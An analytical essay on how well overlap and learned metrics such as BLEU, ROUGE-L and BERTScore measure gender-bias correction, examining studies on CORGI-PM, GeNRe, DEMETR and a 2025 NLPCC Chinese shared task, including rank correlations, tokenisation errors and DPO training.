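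The BLEU scores came from the contest's official news test set, not from the WinoMT sentences, so the correlation can't show that BLEU detects wrong genders. It shows that systems which translate news well also tend to work out that "her" refers to the doctor. This is probably because a better system follows the grammar of a sentence more reliably, which helps it with both news and pronouns.

The weakest Czech system fits this explanation. Its BLEU was 20.3, five points below the next-lowest system, and it got 49.9% of the genders right, compared with 83.6% for the system with the best gender accuracy. In 248 of its 3,418 test sentences, compared with an average of 90 across all systems, the program couldn't determine the gender of the profession, usually because the translation was faulty. Kocmi and colleagues counted these cases as errors, so poor translation lowered the gender score directly.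 But these cases account for at most 7 of the 34 percentage points between the two systems. The weak system also did far worse on women than on men.

The correlation also seems to pool the four languages, in which case differences between languages contribute to it. BLEU scores for Czech and Russian aren't comparable, and the gender scores for Russian are low partly because the program failed to recognise more than 12% of the professions.

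The same experiment gave the opposite result for another measure of bias. Kocmi and colleagues also measured how much more accurate each system was on stereotypical sentences, such as those with a female nurse, than on sentences that reverse the stereotype. This gap had a low positive correlation with BLEU, so systems with higher BLEU scores tended to rely on stereotypes slightly more. The most accurate Polish system got 71.2% of the genders right but had a gap of 27.6 points. The least accurate got 46.1% right and had a gap of only 4.3 points, probably because it used the masculine for most people, whatever their job.

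A similar correlation is likely when an evaluator compares bias correction systems of very different quality. A system that garbles its sentences will neither match the reference nor reliably remove the bias, so it will rank near the bottom on both. Such a correlation is little help in choosing between two competent systems. The two French cascades in MuST-SHE were both competent and had equal BLEU scores, but one produced nearly twice as many words in the wrong gender.

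### Gender-neutral rewriting

Overlap metrics are most likely to work for gender-neutral rewriting, a type of bias correction that only replaces gendered forms with neutral ones. English has few neutral substitutes for "he" other than "they", so a correct output will often be identical to the reference.

Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *GeNRe*, list several English rewriters from 2021 and compare how two research groups fared when they trained neural models on sentences that hand-written rules had neutralised. The model by Sun and colleagues did worse than the rules, while Vanmassenhove and colleagues got better results from theirs. To judge how much such comparisons say about gender, one has to know what a copy would have scored. The DEMETR sentence about the athlete can serve as an example, with "They have been unable to relieve the pain ..." as the reference:

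| Beginning of the output | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| "He has been unable" (source unchanged) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| "They has been unable" | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| "The athlete has been unable" | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| "They have been unable" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Copying the input unchanged already scores 0.89 BLEU, so a system's edits can add at most 0.11. A system that averages 0.95 on sentences like this one seems almost perfect, but it has covered only slightly more than half the distance between the copy and the reference. Reporting the score as a share of that distance makes sense here, as long as nearly every correct output uses "they". The output in the third row uses "the athlete" instead, and it scores below the copy even though it is neutral and grammatical.

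In the second row, "They has" removes the gender but breaks the grammar, and BLEU rises by only 0.01 because most of the n-grams that contained "he" also contained "has". Almost all of the gain in BLEU comes from also correcting the verb. That may be acceptable to someone who wants publishable sentences, but it means a system that neutralises every pronoun can still get a low BLEU score if it conjugates verbs badly.

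French makes the task harder because a noun's gender also affects articles, adjectives and some participles. French speakers use the masculine plural for mixed groups, and the system by Doyen and Todirascu replaces such plurals with collective nouns, whose grammatical gender doesn't depend on who belongs to the group. "Les lecteurs assidus financent le journal chaque mois" ("Avid readers fund the newspaper every month") becomes "Le lectorat assidu finance le journal chaque mois", with "readership" in place of "readers". The rule-based version looks up the noun in a dictionary of 315 entries, finds the words that depend on it and re-inflects them. Doyen and Todirascu also trained two language models on the output of these rules and tested Claude 3 Opus, which performed almost as well as the rules when given the dictionary. For the evaluation, they neutralised 500 sentences by hand, half from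 Wikipedia and half from the proceedings of the European Parliament.

The change from plural to singular helps an overlap metric penalize an unchanged copy of the source. In the sentence about readers, four words in a row change, and the copy gets a BLEU of only 0.45 if capitals are ignored. The change can also help the metric rank a valid alternative to the reference above the copy. For example, if the source is "Les soldats ont quitté la ville" ("The soldiers have left the town"), the reference might be "L'armée a quitté la ville", with "army" for "soldiers". The dictionary also allows "régiment", and "Le régiment a quitté la ville" scores 0.61 while the copy scores 0.41, since both collective nouns take the singular verb "a" and the masculine plural takes "ont". BLEU has no information about gender, and it ranks these two outputs correctly because the verb happens to change along with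 the gendered noun.

Longer sentences weaken this effect. If only an article and the noun next to it change in the middle of a 25-token sentence, an unchanged copy scores 0.85. Such small changes may be common, since the annotators who checked the inflections in the 500 test sentences found only about one dependent word for every two sentences. By design, the system copies any sentence in which its rules find no noun from the dictionary, on the assumption that the sentence is already neutral. Masculine plurals missing from the dictionary therefore stay in the output, which still earns most of the available score.

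Grammatical mistakes also lower the score. With Doyen and Todirascu's additional rules, the program inflected 75.35% of the dependent words correctly. If it leaves the plural "s" on "assidu" in the sentence about the readership, BLEU falls from 1.00 to 0.66, although the sentence is just as neutral.

There is also more than one way to write gender-neutral French. A writer can use a word such as "personne", which has the same form for women and men, or write both endings with a raised dot, as in "professeur·e". The references for GeNRe follow one technique, so the output of a system that used another would match fewer n-grams throughout. The argument for overlap metrics depends on there being few correct answers, but there are few partly because the evaluator chose to accept only one technique.

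### Do learned metrics do better?

A learned metric uses a neural network to compare texts. BERTScore uses a language model to represent each word in context as numbers, then matches it to the closest word in the reference, so in principle it can credit "people" where the reference has "humanity". BLEURT and COMET also start from a language model, but their developers trained them further on human ratings of translations.

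In DEMETR these metrics passed well over 90% of the tests with critical errors. They usually give the better of two otherwise identical translations a higher score, which BLEU often failed to do. Karpinska and colleagues also measured how much each error lowered the score, as a fraction of the drop caused by replacing the whole translation with a full stop. For BERTScore, this fraction was 0.067 for a wrong gender and 0.044 for a wrong number. It was 0.33 for putting the entire sentence in lower case, five times as much as for a wrong gender, and 0.26 for separating punctuation marks from words with spaces.

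BERTScore changes when the pronoun changes, but only slightly. The outputs of two real systems nearly always differ in other ways too, so a system that removes the bias but formats its text oddly could score below one that leaves the bias in and formats its text well. The learned metrics are a clear improvement for detecting a single changed word, but a much smaller one for ranking systems by how much bias they removed.

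Some learned metrics, called quality estimators, score the output against the source alone, without a reference. This is useful for bias correction because nobody has to write corrections first. But COMET-QE, one of the two that Karpinska and colleagues tested, had low accuracy on gender errors. It did no better than chance when the translation was replaced with an unrelated sentence, and it gave higher scores to translations without their final punctuation mark 88% of the time. The other, PRISM-QE, passed 96.7% of the tests with critical errors, so not all quality estimators share this weakness.

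A more basic difficulty is that a translation estimator rewards fidelity to the source, which in bias correction is the biased sentence, and the most faithful output is a copy. If an evaluator uses BERTScore to compare outputs directly with their sources, a system that changes nothing gets the highest possible score. In *ACES*, a collection of tests for translation metrics, Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) recommend metrics that give more weight to the source and less to surface overlap with the reference. Less reliance on overlap would help with valid alternatives like "people". More weight on the source suits translation, but in bias correction it would favour copying unless the metric could also identify which part of the source had to be removed.

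Learned metrics can themselves be biased. They are neural networks trained on text in which some professions occur mostly with "he" and others mostly with "she", and they may give higher scores to the combinations that were more common in that text. BLEU and ROUGE treat men and women alike by construction, since "he" and "she" are equal mismatches where the reference has "they". METEOR is slightly less neutral, because its English dictionary lists "man" but not "woman" as a synonym of "humanity".

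Giving a quality estimator the surrounding text, which often reveals a person's gender, reduces its errors when the correct form is masculine but not when it is feminine. *GAMBIT+* (Filandrianos, Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues, 2025) describes gender bias in these estimators as "comparatively underexplored" next to bias in translation systems, and presents a set of test cases for it. The two kinds of bias can reinforce each other, because some translation systems generate several candidates and use an estimator to pick the best one. An estimator that favors masculine forms will then increase their number in the output.

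## Four systems scored by metrics and by people in Chinese

Unlike the tests described so far, a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues had people rate how much bias remained in corrected sentences. The study compared four systems on CORGI-PM and also scored them with BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. This seems to be the most direct comparison between overlap scores and human ratings of bias correction. All four systems are versions of GPT-3, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2020, so the results don't show how well current models correct bias. The comparison between metrics and human ratings still matters because researchers use the same metrics today.

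### The systems and the raters

Three of the systems are Ada, Babbage and Curie, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training). Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned them on biased sentences, each followed by its human correction. The training set has about 4,170 such pairs and the test set has about 520 biased sentences, based on dividing the corpus's character totals by its average sentence lengths.

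The fourth system is Davinci, which has 175 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues gave it an instruction without any examples ("zero-shot"): "Eliminate the gender bias contained in the sentence." They didn't fine-tune it because of the cost and because they had seen no gain from Babbage to the larger Curie.

Davinci also differed from the other three models because Zhang and colleagues used an editing version of it. OpenAI introduced its editing versions as able to change existing text, while earlier versions only continued it. Davinci therefore revised the biased sentence it was given, whereas the other three wrote a new sentence after it.

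The raters saw the outputs mixed in with the human corrections, without knowing the source of each text, and scored them from 1 to 7 for coherence and for gender bias. Zhang and colleagues call the raters "our annotators", so the raters may be the same people who wrote the corrections. If so, some could have recognised their own sentences, and they may also have liked the style of the three models trained on their corrections.

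### The results

| System | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L F1 | Coherence (high is good) | Gender bias (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davinci, zero-shot | 0.776 | 0.879 | 0.203 | 0.211 | 0.205 | 5.25 | 0.96 |
| Ada, fine-tuned | 0.288 | 0.429 | 0.407 | 0.180 | 0.250 | 5.98 | 1.13 |
| Babbage, fine-tuned | 0.359 | 0.504 | 0.716 | 0.310 | 0.432 | 6.32 | 0.69 |
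| Curie, fine-tuned | 0.364 | 0.506 | 0.692 | 0.316 | 0.434 | 6.21 | 1.20 |

Davinci's BLEU is more than twice that of any other system, and its METEOR is also by far the highest. But it has the lowest ROUGE-L F1, which is hard to reconcile with its BLEU, and the raters found its sentences the least coherent. They rated Babbage best on both coherence and remaining bias, although it has less than a hundredth of Davinci's parameters.

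Davinci scored highest on BLEU and METEOR, and Curie scored highest on ROUGE-L F1. The raters, however, judged Babbage the most coherent and least biased of the four systems, and Curie the most biased.

### Rank correlations over four systems

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. If d is the difference between a system's two ranks and n is the number of systems, then

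ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

which for four systems is 1 − Σd²/10. BLEU puts the systems in the order Davinci, Curie, Babbage, Ada. The order for coherence is Babbage, Curie, Ada, Davinci. The ranks differ by 3 for Davinci, 0 for Curie, 2 for Babbage and 1 for Ada. The squares add up to 14, so ρ is −0.4.

The table gives the same calculation for every automatic score. For bias, the least biased system ranks first, so a positive number means that the metric tends to rank less biased systems higher.

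| Automatic score | Correlation with coherence | Correlation with low bias |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | −0.4 | 0 |
| METEOR | −0.4 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| ROUGE-L precision | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.8 | −0.4 |

Four systems are too few to establish that ROUGE-L is a good measure of coherence or that BLEU is a bad one. Four systems can be ranked in only 24 orders. A metric that ranked them at random would have a 17% chance (4 of 24) of reaching a correlation of 0.8 or more, and a 75% chance (18 of 24) of reaching a correlation at least 0.4 away from zero in either direction.

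Even perfect agreement between two rankings of four systems is weak evidence, since it has a 1 in 24 chance of arising by luck. According to the University of York's *Upper Critical Values of Spearman's Rank Correlation Coefficient Rs*, a one-sided test with four items needs a correlation of exactly 1 at the 5% level, and no correlation is high enough at the 2.5% level, so none can pass the usual two-sided test at 5%. ROUGE-L recall does have a correlation of 1 with coherence, but this is one of ten correlations in the table, and there was no reason to single it out in advance.

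The correlations also depend on tiny differences. Curie leads Babbage on BLEU by 0.005. If Babbage had led by the same margin, the correlation between BLEU and low bias would be 0.6 instead of 0. Ada and Curie are 0.07 points apart on the bias scale, and reversing their order instead would make the correlation 0.4. With both changes it would be 0.8, which could be presented as a success for BLEU.

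Using the scores instead of the ranks gives worse results. Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, is −0.90 between BLEU and coherence. Removing Davinci changes this strong negative correlation to a strong positive one, +0.93.

Translation researchers have run into the same problem with larger samples. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, reanalysed the systems and human ratings from the 2019 WMT translation contest. For English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation with the ratings fell from 0.85 to 0.58 when they removed two outliers among the 11 systems. For Gujarati to English, removing one outlier raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.97. They also calculated correlations for groups of four systems. For German to English, BLEU correlated perfectly with the ratings for the systems ranked second to fifth, but its correlation was −1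 for the top four, even though the two groups share three systems.

Mathur and colleagues think even the usual 10 to 15 systems per language pair are too few to tell whether metrics become less reliable as systems improve. They also suggest that BLEU may have done poorly in some earlier contests because those contests mixed types of system, and strong rule-based translators tended to get low BLEU scores. Davinci similarly differs from the other systems here, but its BLEU score is high.

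A comparison of four systems can still cast doubt on the claim that a higher BLEU score reliably means a better correction. One case where the scores and the human ratings disagree is enough, provided the ratings are sound. Measuring how often they disagree would take a much larger sample.

### Did cautious editing earn Davinci its scores?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Davinci making "more conservative edits" than the fine-tuned models. It keeps most of the original sentence and changes only pronouns and adjectives, which they think helps it on metrics that focus on precision, such as BLEU and METEOR.

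This is plausible because a copied sentence can score well. The description of METEOR is wrong, since METEOR gives most of its weight to recall, but the error hardly matters because keeping the original wording also raises recall.

This explanation is untested, however. Zhang and colleagues don't report what an unchanged copy of the test sentences would score, how many sentences Davinci left unchanged or how much of each sentence it altered. If unchanged copies scored 0.75, Davinci's 0.776 would come almost entirely from text it left alone. If they scored 0.50, Davinci's edits would have brought the text much closer to the references, and "conservative" editing would not explain its lead well.

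Cautious editing could explain Davinci's scores on two of the three metrics, but it should also have raised its ROUGE-L score, and Davinci came last on that metric. The explanation is therefore incomplete at best.

Output length may be another reason for the gap in BLEU. ROUGE-L recall divides by the length of the reference and precision divides by the length of the output, so recall divided by precision gives the length of the output relative to the reference. This ratio is 2.3 for Babbage (0.716/0.310), 2.3 for Ada, 2.2 for Curie and 0.96 for Davinci. The ratios are rough because the scores are averages over many sentences. Davinci's scores also suggest a possible error in the ROUGE-L columns, which could make the ratios wrong.

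If these figures are about right, the fine-tuned models wrote more than twice as much text as the annotators, which alone would limit their BLEU. When an output is 2.3 times as long as its reference, at most 1/2.3 of its words can match, so BLEU can't exceed about 0.43 even if the output contains the whole reference. Davinci's lead would then come as much from the other systems' extra length as from its own caution.

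It is unclear where the extra text came from. The models may have learned to add comments as the annotators did, but the human corrections in the test set are only about 5% longer than the originals, so adding them at the same rate wouldn't double the length. Perhaps the models kept writing after the end of the correction. The raters gave the models around 6 for coherence, so whatever text the raters saw must have read well.

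### Conservative edits and remaining bias

Davinci hardly changed the sentences, yet its bias score of 0.96 is the second lowest, below Ada's 1.13 and Curie's 1.20, so the ratings don't support a link between high overlap and leftover bias. Davinci ranks first by BLEU and second by the raters' bias scores, so BLEU was not far off on bias for this system. It was further off for Curie, which ranks second by BLEU but was rated the most biased, and for Babbage, which ranks third but was rated the least biased.

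Removing bias can take only a small edit. The annotators often changed a single noun, as in the sentence about the cleaning woman, and a system that makes the same change removes the bias while keeping nearly every word. Overlap did not track the ratings in either direction in this experiment, which therefore gives no evidence that a system with more overlap leaves more bias.

Davinci's low coherence score is more puzzling. If it kept most of each sentence, the raters mostly read Chinese written by people, which should have been fluent. Davinci's few edits may have damaged the sentences, for instance by inserting a noun that clashes with the rest, or the original sentences may have seemed awkward out of context. Ratings of the unedited sentences would settle this, but Zhang and colleagues don't give any.

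### Problems with the bias ratings

Two of the four average bias scores, 0.96 for Davinci and 0.69 for Babbage, are impossible on the scale as described, because its lowest grade is 1.

Perhaps the raters graded from 0 to 7 instead of 1 to 7, which would fit the averages for both bias and coherence. A scale from 0 to 6 would fit the bias averages but not the coherence averages, because Babbage and Curie average more than 6 for coherence. If the raters gave whole numbers starting from 0, at least 31% of Babbage's bias grades must have been zeros, which is reasonable if 0 meant "no bias at all".

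Another possibility is that someone subtracted 1 from every bias score, which would not change the order of the systems. Someone may instead have counted blank entries as zeros, in which case missing grades could partly explain Babbage's first place. A 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, who include three of the original researchers, describes the same 1 to 7 scale but reports no human scores, so it doesn't settle the question.

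Whatever the scale was, all four averages lie near the bottom of it, within 0.51 points of each other. The raters saw little bias in any system's output, but without a score for the unedited sentences, we can't tell how much bias the systems removed. If raters would have given those sentences a 4, every system removed most of the bias. If they would have given them a 1.3, the systems removed almost none, and the ranking reflects only small chance differences. The second case is possible because some biased sentences in the corpus are mild, such as the one about the woman in gold heels.

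The table also omits scores for the human corrections, although the raters graded them shuffled in with the other texts. Those scores would show what a careful person can achieve. If the human corrections averaged 0.7 for bias, Babbage would be as good as the annotators, but if they averaged 0.1, it would still be leaving more bias than they did. The coherence score of 6.32 could likewise be above or below the human level.

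Zhang and colleagues also don't say how many sentences were graded or how many raters graded them, and they give no confidence intervals. Suppose individual grades have a standard deviation of 1 point and each system's grades are independent. Distinguishing Ada from Curie, whose bias scores differ by 0.07, would then take about 1,570 grades per system, three times the number of biased sentences in the test set. Distinguishing Davinci from Ada, which differ by 0.17, would take about 270. Comparing the systems on the same sentences would reduce these numbers, but a few dozen grades per system would probably still be too few to order the three. Zhang and colleagues report an agreement of 0.987 between annotators for "mitigation", but this figure comes from the checks on the corpus, and they give none for the grading of system outputs.

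The raters had no scale for meaning preservation, which matters more if some outputs were twice as long as they should have been. A fluent, harmless sentence about something else would get top marks for both coherence and bias, so we can't tell from the ratings whether Babbage won by correcting the text faithfully or by inventing harmless content. Its high ROUGE-L recall suggests that it kept much of the expected content, but ROUGE-L is an overlap score, so it can't independently support the ratings.

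Davinci was only prompted, while the other three systems were fine-tuned. It also differs from them in size and training, and it is an editing model, so any of these differences could explain why its scores are so different. A fairer comparison would have included a fine-tuned Davinci, or Curie with only an instruction. Zhang and colleagues take Babbage's better ratings as a sign that their corpus is good training material. They may well be right, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of the corpus from the difference between an editing model and one that continues text.

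Nobody can now fill these gaps by rerunning the systems, because OpenAI shut down Ada, Babbage, Curie, their fine-tuned versions and the Davinci editing model on 4 January 2024 (OpenAI, *Deprecations*). OpenAI announced the decision in *GPT-4 API general availability*, where it called the editing service "an early exploratory API", so Davinci's results come from a short-lived experimental product. People could still give the old outputs new ratings if Zhang and colleagues kept them. Other researchers have since tried newer models on the Chinese data. In *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, for example, Cheng, Zan and colleagues (2025) scored the corrections with BLEU and collected no human ratings.

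### Ratings of inclusive Polish

A related task, translation into gender-inclusive language, provides better evidence about single outputs. In *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning*, Wróblewska and Żuk (2025) used a fine-tuned model to translate English into gender-inclusive Polish. This form of Polish names women as well as men or uses neutral expressions, instead of using the masculine for everyone as conventional Polish does. A human evaluator rated 57 translations with high BLEU scores and 57 with low scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

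| Criterion | High-BLEU translations | Low-BLEU translations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.05 | 1.33 | 2.72 |
| Structure | 4.63 | 3.02 | 1.61 |
| Gender inclusivity | 4.25 | 3.58 | 0.67 |
| Clarity | 4.95 | 4.33 | 0.61 |
| Linguistic correctness | 4.96 | 4.51 | 0.46 |

BLEU was good at finding translations with missing content and much worse at finding those with non-inclusive language. Wróblewska and Żuk conclude that inclusivity is only weakly associated with BLEU, but the association isn't negligible. Of the words the evaluator counted as needing an inclusive form, the model gave a correct one for 62.8% in the high-BLEU group and 48.3% in the low-BLEU group. However, comparing the two ends of the BLEU range makes any link look stronger than it is among ordinary outputs, and the low-BLEU translations were so incomplete that they were bound to do worse on other measures.

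The same researchers also tested bias correction itself by having models rewrite conventional Polish texts in inclusive language. People did not rate these rewrites, but the researchers measured directly whether the models made the required changes. Their F1 score compares the words a model added with the words that appear in the reference but not in the source. Before counting, a program converts the different ways of writing a masculine and feminine pair into one form, so a model isn't penalized for using a slash where the annotator used an asterisk.

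The best argument for BLEU so far is its rank correlation of 0.94 with F1 across 21 systems, produced by fine-tuning seven models in three versions each. The systems had all learned the same conventions from the same data, and the task leaves less freedom in wording than correcting a sexist remark, so it was fair to score them against the wording of the reference. But F1 depends on the same references as BLEU, so it would also penalize a valid alternative that no annotator wrote. And because the 21 systems are variants of only seven models, the effective sample is smaller than 21.

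BLEU is also a poor guide here to how much editing remains. The 21 systems all have BLEU scores between 90.5 and 95.2 out of 100, while their F1 ranges from 34.8 to 68.7. The system with the lowest F1 made fewer than half of the required changes and still got a BLEU of 91.3. Mistral-Nemo, which was given a few examples but not fine-tuned, got a BLEU of 68.4 and an F1 of 1.2.

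## A shared task ranked by overlap alone

The organisers of a 2025 contest on correcting gender bias in Chinese text ranked systems' rewrites by overlap scores alone. The contest was part of NLPCC, a conference on natural language processing and Chinese computing, and used data from CORGI-PM. Teams had to detect gender bias, classify it and rewrite biased sentences. Li and colleagues scored each system's rewrites by the mean of BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L F1. Two participating teams, Wu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues, list 200 test sentences for the rewriting task, though a footnote in the organisers' overview mentions only 100 new samples per task.

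Li and colleagues published only the mean scores. Wu and colleagues, whose team was called Cloud Lab, also published the scores on each metric for the four teams that did best across all three tasks.

| Team | Mean | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L precision | ROUGE-L recall | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZZU-NLP | 0.294 | 0.013 | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.452 | 0.452 |
| Team0071 | 0.293 | – | – | – | – | – |
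| YNU-HPCC | 0.293 | 0.013 | 0.414 | 0.472 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| Prompt | 0.288 | 0.011 | 0.418 | 0.430 | 0.462 | 0.434 |
| IR901 | 0.271 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Cloud Lab | 0.265 | 0.009 | 0.391 | 0.367 | 0.461 | 0.394 |
| MAP-Neo (organisers' baseline) | 0.091 | – | – | – | – | – |

BLEU hardly affects this ranking. The four known BLEU scores differ by at most 0.004, which changes the mean by about 0.001, while those four teams' means span 0.029. Those teams would rank in the same order without BLEU.

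Cloud Lab fell behind mainly on ROUGE-L precision. Its recall was higher than the winner's, so it reproduced slightly more of the references. But the ratio of recall to precision suggests that its outputs were about 1.26 times as long as the references, compared with 0.97 for ZZU-NLP. Wu and colleagues prompted the model to rewrite the sentence and also return an assessment of it, which may explain the extra text. Nobody checked whether that text made the sentences more or less biased, and the annotators also sometimes added comments.

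The differences at the top are too small to mean much. ZZU-NLP leads YNU-HPCC by 0.0007 before rounding. If the gap between two systems varies across sentences with a standard deviation of 0.1, its standard error over 200 sentences is 0.007, ten times this lead. PyPI's *sacreBLEU*, the documentation of a widely used BLEU program, describes a standard check that rescores the systems on many random samples of the test sentences. In its example, a lead of 0.1 points out of 100 between two translation systems is not significant (p = 0.31). ZZU-NLP's lead is 0.07 points on that scale, and Li and colleagues report no such test.

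### One sentence, three ways of counting

A BLEU of 0.013 is hard to reconcile with a ROUGE-L of 0.452 if both metrics counted the same tokens. The winner's ROUGE-L precision means that nearly half of its output tokens appear in the reference in the same order. With a unigram precision of 0.46, the bigram, trigram and 4-gram precisions would have to average about 0.004, or one match in 250, to bring BLEU down to 0.013. Two rewrites of the same sentence that share half their tokens normally share whole phrases too.

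Tokenisation may be the explanation. The CORGI-PM sentence about the cleaning woman, 清洁阿姨一边扫地一边赞扬。, has the human correction 清洁工一边扫地一边赞扬。 If a system returns the source unchanged, a scoring program can compare the two sentences by single characters or by words. Counted by words, the source has seven tokens, 清洁 / 阿姨 / 一边 / 扫地 / 一边 / 赞扬 / 。, and the reference has six, because 清洁工 ("cleaner") is one word. A program that splits only at spaces finds none and treats each sentence as a single token.

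| Unit | Tokens in output and reference | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 13 and 12 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Words | 7 and 6 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Text between spaces | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If BLEU split the text at spaces while METEOR and ROUGE-L used words, the scores would be 0, 0.82 and 0.77. On the leaderboard, too, BLEU is close to zero and the other two are not.

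This mistake is easy to make with standard software. The default tokeniser in sacreBLEU doesn't separate Chinese characters, and the program doesn't detect the language, so the user has to select the Chinese setting. In the documentation's own example, the same Japanese text, which also lacks spaces, scores 2.1 with the default and 14.5 with a Japanese tokeniser. A blogger, samyuan1990, in *Is BLEU Outdated for Translation Tasks?*, got 0.00 for a Chinese text with the default, which found 4 tokens in it, and 38.75 with the Chinese setting, which found 145. (The script pairs some references with the wrong sentences, so neither score measures the quality of the translation.)

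ROUGE programs vary as well. Hugging Face's wraps Google's version and is designed for text with spaces between the tokens. According to a reply in the forum thread *ROUGE score problem*, the tokeniser in one common package deletes all non-English characters, which can produce scores of 0. TorchMetrics' *ROUGE Score* describes a program meant to imitate that package.

Tools made for Chinese avoid this but split the text into different units. Isaac-JL-Chen, in *Rouge-Chinese*, tells users to divide the text into words first, with a program such as jieba. A multilingual ROUGE tool on GitHub splits Chinese into characters. LlamaFactory's scoring script (2025) uses characters for BLEU and jieba words for ROUGE. Wu and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both trained their models with LlamaFactory, but neither paper mentions using the script.

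Other researchers have run into the same problem. *M2QA* (2024), a multilingual question-answering test, reports that a standard scoring script treated unspaced Chinese as "one long token", and that the results changed substantially once the script used the word segmenter jieba. *MTG* (2021), a text generation benchmark, attributes its relatively high BLEU scores for Chinese to counting characters. Tokenisation also affects scores in languages that put spaces between words. Post's *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018) compares different ways of processing the same references and finds that BLEU changes by about 1 point out of 100 on average, and by up to 1.8.

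A tokenisation mismatch is therefore a likely cause of the contest's low BLEU scores, but Li and colleagues don't name their programs or tokenisers, so it isn't established. Treating each sentence as one token, with a score of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, doesn't quite explain the scores, because the average over 200 sentences would be a multiple of 0.005, and 0.013, 0.011 and 0.009 are not. But a few spaces or Latin commas could split some sentences into several long pieces, and occasional matches between pieces could produce such small scores. The organisers may instead have averaged BLEU over single sentences without smoothing, which gives zero to any output without a matching 4-gram. This would require nearly all the outputs to lack such a match, which is hard to believe given their METEOR and ROUGE-L scores.

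### Davinci's conflicting scores

The earlier CORGI-PM results conflict in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues reported a BLEU of 0.776 and a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.205 for Davinci, so here ROUGE-L looks too low.

BLEU's unigram precision is normally the largest of its four precisions, so at least 78% of Davinci's tokens must have matched the reference. Even if the other three precisions were all 1, the 4-gram precision would have to be at least 0.36 (0.776⁴). But Davinci's ROUGE-L precision of 0.211 means only about a fifth of its output appears in the reference in the same order.

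With the cautious edits that Zhang and colleagues describe, the longest common subsequence should include nearly every matching word. Both scores could be right if Davinci had instead cut each sentence into five long blocks and reversed their order. Most n-grams inside the blocks would still match, but the longest common subsequence would contain little more than one block.

Different averaging methods might explain part of the gap between Davinci's BLEU and ROUGE-L scores. BLEU usually pools its counts over the whole test set, which gives long sentences more weight, while ROUGE-L is usually a plain average over sentences. For this to contribute to the gap, Davinci would have had to keep the long sentences almost intact and wreck most of the short ones.

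If the description of the edits is right, the two scores can hardly come from the same tokens. Zhang and colleagues name the metrics but not the tokeniser. A tokenisation mismatch that affected all four systems equally wouldn't obviously put Davinci last on ROUGE-L, because the fine-tuned models' scores would have dropped too. Perhaps Davinci's outputs, which came from a different OpenAI service, went through a different script, or someone copied the wrong numbers into the table.

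An error here would also change the comparison with the human ratings. If Davinci really had the highest ROUGE-L F1 of the four, as its BLEU and METEOR scores suggest, ROUGE-L would rank the systems as BLEU does, and ROUGE-L's rank correlation with coherence would fall from 0.8 to −0.4.

### What the winning system learned

Cheng and colleagues, who entered as ZZU-NLP, started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on human corrections and then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. For each biased sentence, the preferred answer was the annotator's correction. GPT-4 wrote the rejected answer and was instructed to keep the bias and distort the meaning, remove the bias but distort the meaning, or keep both the bias and the meaning.

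If x is the prompt with the biased sentence, y₁ the human correction and y₀ the GPT-4 rewrite, the loss for one pair is

loss = −log σ( β · log[π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β · log[π(y₀|x) / π_ref(y₀|x)] )

Here π is the probability the model in training gives to a text, π_ref is the probability from a fixed reference model, and σ is the logistic function. The constant β controls how far the model may move from the reference. The loss falls when the human correction becomes more probable relative to the GPT-4 rewrite.

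| System | Validation score |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instructions only | 0.218 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, DPO with a different debiasing data set | 0.223 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned on human corrections | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.259 |
| Full method, without extra CORGI-PM data | 0.265 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with a reward model steering its choice of words | 0.269 |
| Full method | 0.286 |

It isn't clear what these correction scores measure. Cheng and colleagues name BLEU as their metric for correction, but their validation score is 0.286, while their system's official BLEU on the test set was 0.013. The validation score is close to the system's official three-metric mean of 0.294, so it is probably a mean of the same three metrics. Wu and colleagues are also unclear, giving Cloud Lab's correction score as 0.265 in one table and up to 0.394, its official ROUGE-L F1, in another.

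Whatever the metric, the gain of 0.027 over GPT-4o could reflect less bias or closer imitation of the annotators. The training does reward removing bias, because two of the three kinds of rejected rewrite keep it. But annotators wrote every preferred answer and GPT-4 wrote every rejected one, so a model can also lower the loss by writing more like the annotators and less like GPT-4. The evaluation rewards this too, because its references come from the same corpus. GPT-4o had no such training, and it would lose points for any good correction worded differently from the references.

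Some of the results suggest imitation of the annotators' style. DPO with a different debiasing data set raised the score by only 0.005, and Cheng and colleagues suggest that the data didn't fit the task well. The model may have learned little from it about removing bias from Chinese sentences, or it may just not have learned the annotators' style. Adding more CORGI-PM data raised the score from 0.265 to 0.286, which fits either explanation.

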